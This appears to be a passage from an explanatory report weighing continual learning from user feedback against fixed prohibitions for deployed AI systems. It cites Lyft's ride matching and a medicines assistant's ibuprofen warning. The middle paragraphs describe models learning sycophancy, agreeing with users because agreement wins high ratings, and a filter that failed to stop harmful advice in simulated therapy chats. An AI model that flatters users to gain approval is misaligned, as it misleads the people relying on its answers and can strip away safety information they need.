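Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue in *Position* (June 2026, unrelated to the well-being paper with the same short title) that a deployed system should never stop learning if it can't reach perfect performance but still receives a signal of how well it is doing. A program that plays checkers perfectly has nothing left to learn, but most systems face a world that changes because of their own actions, outside events, new goals, and situations that never came up in training.

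Apart from Cursor's code suggestions, their main success story is the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that learned continually from the results of matching drivers with riders. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, which added over $30 million in annual revenue, and riders waited less. Lyft ran extensive experiments before introducing the system everywhere.

Lyft's results are good evidence for constant learning when the signal is close to what people need. A completed ride usually means the passenger got where they wanted to go, while a heart on a chatbot's answer is much weaker evidence that the answer helped. Behdin and colleagues also argue that a recommendation system should keep learning because it affects its users' tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' model, learning can go wrong in this situation because the system may be adapting to preferences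 it created.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that fixed rules about what a model must never do are safer than continuing to learn what people like. According to the paper, what people really value in an answer is too complex to express as a choice between two answers. Agreement with the user is easy to notice and tends to go along with high ratings, so the model learns to agree, however much data the developer collects.

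Preference training does not seem to make sycophancy inevitable, because Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favored corrections on most questions. But the argument that it does is convincing where raters share a bias. Prohibitions are also limited because someone still has to detect violations, and a filter did not prevent harmful advice in the simulated therapy conversations.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting feedback change only some things. The company with the medicines assistant could let users' votes decide how long the ibuprofen answer is and how friendly it sounds, but not whether it mentions the kidneys. The company should drop the warning if its pharmacists read new research showing that the combination is safe, but not because users find the warning annoying.
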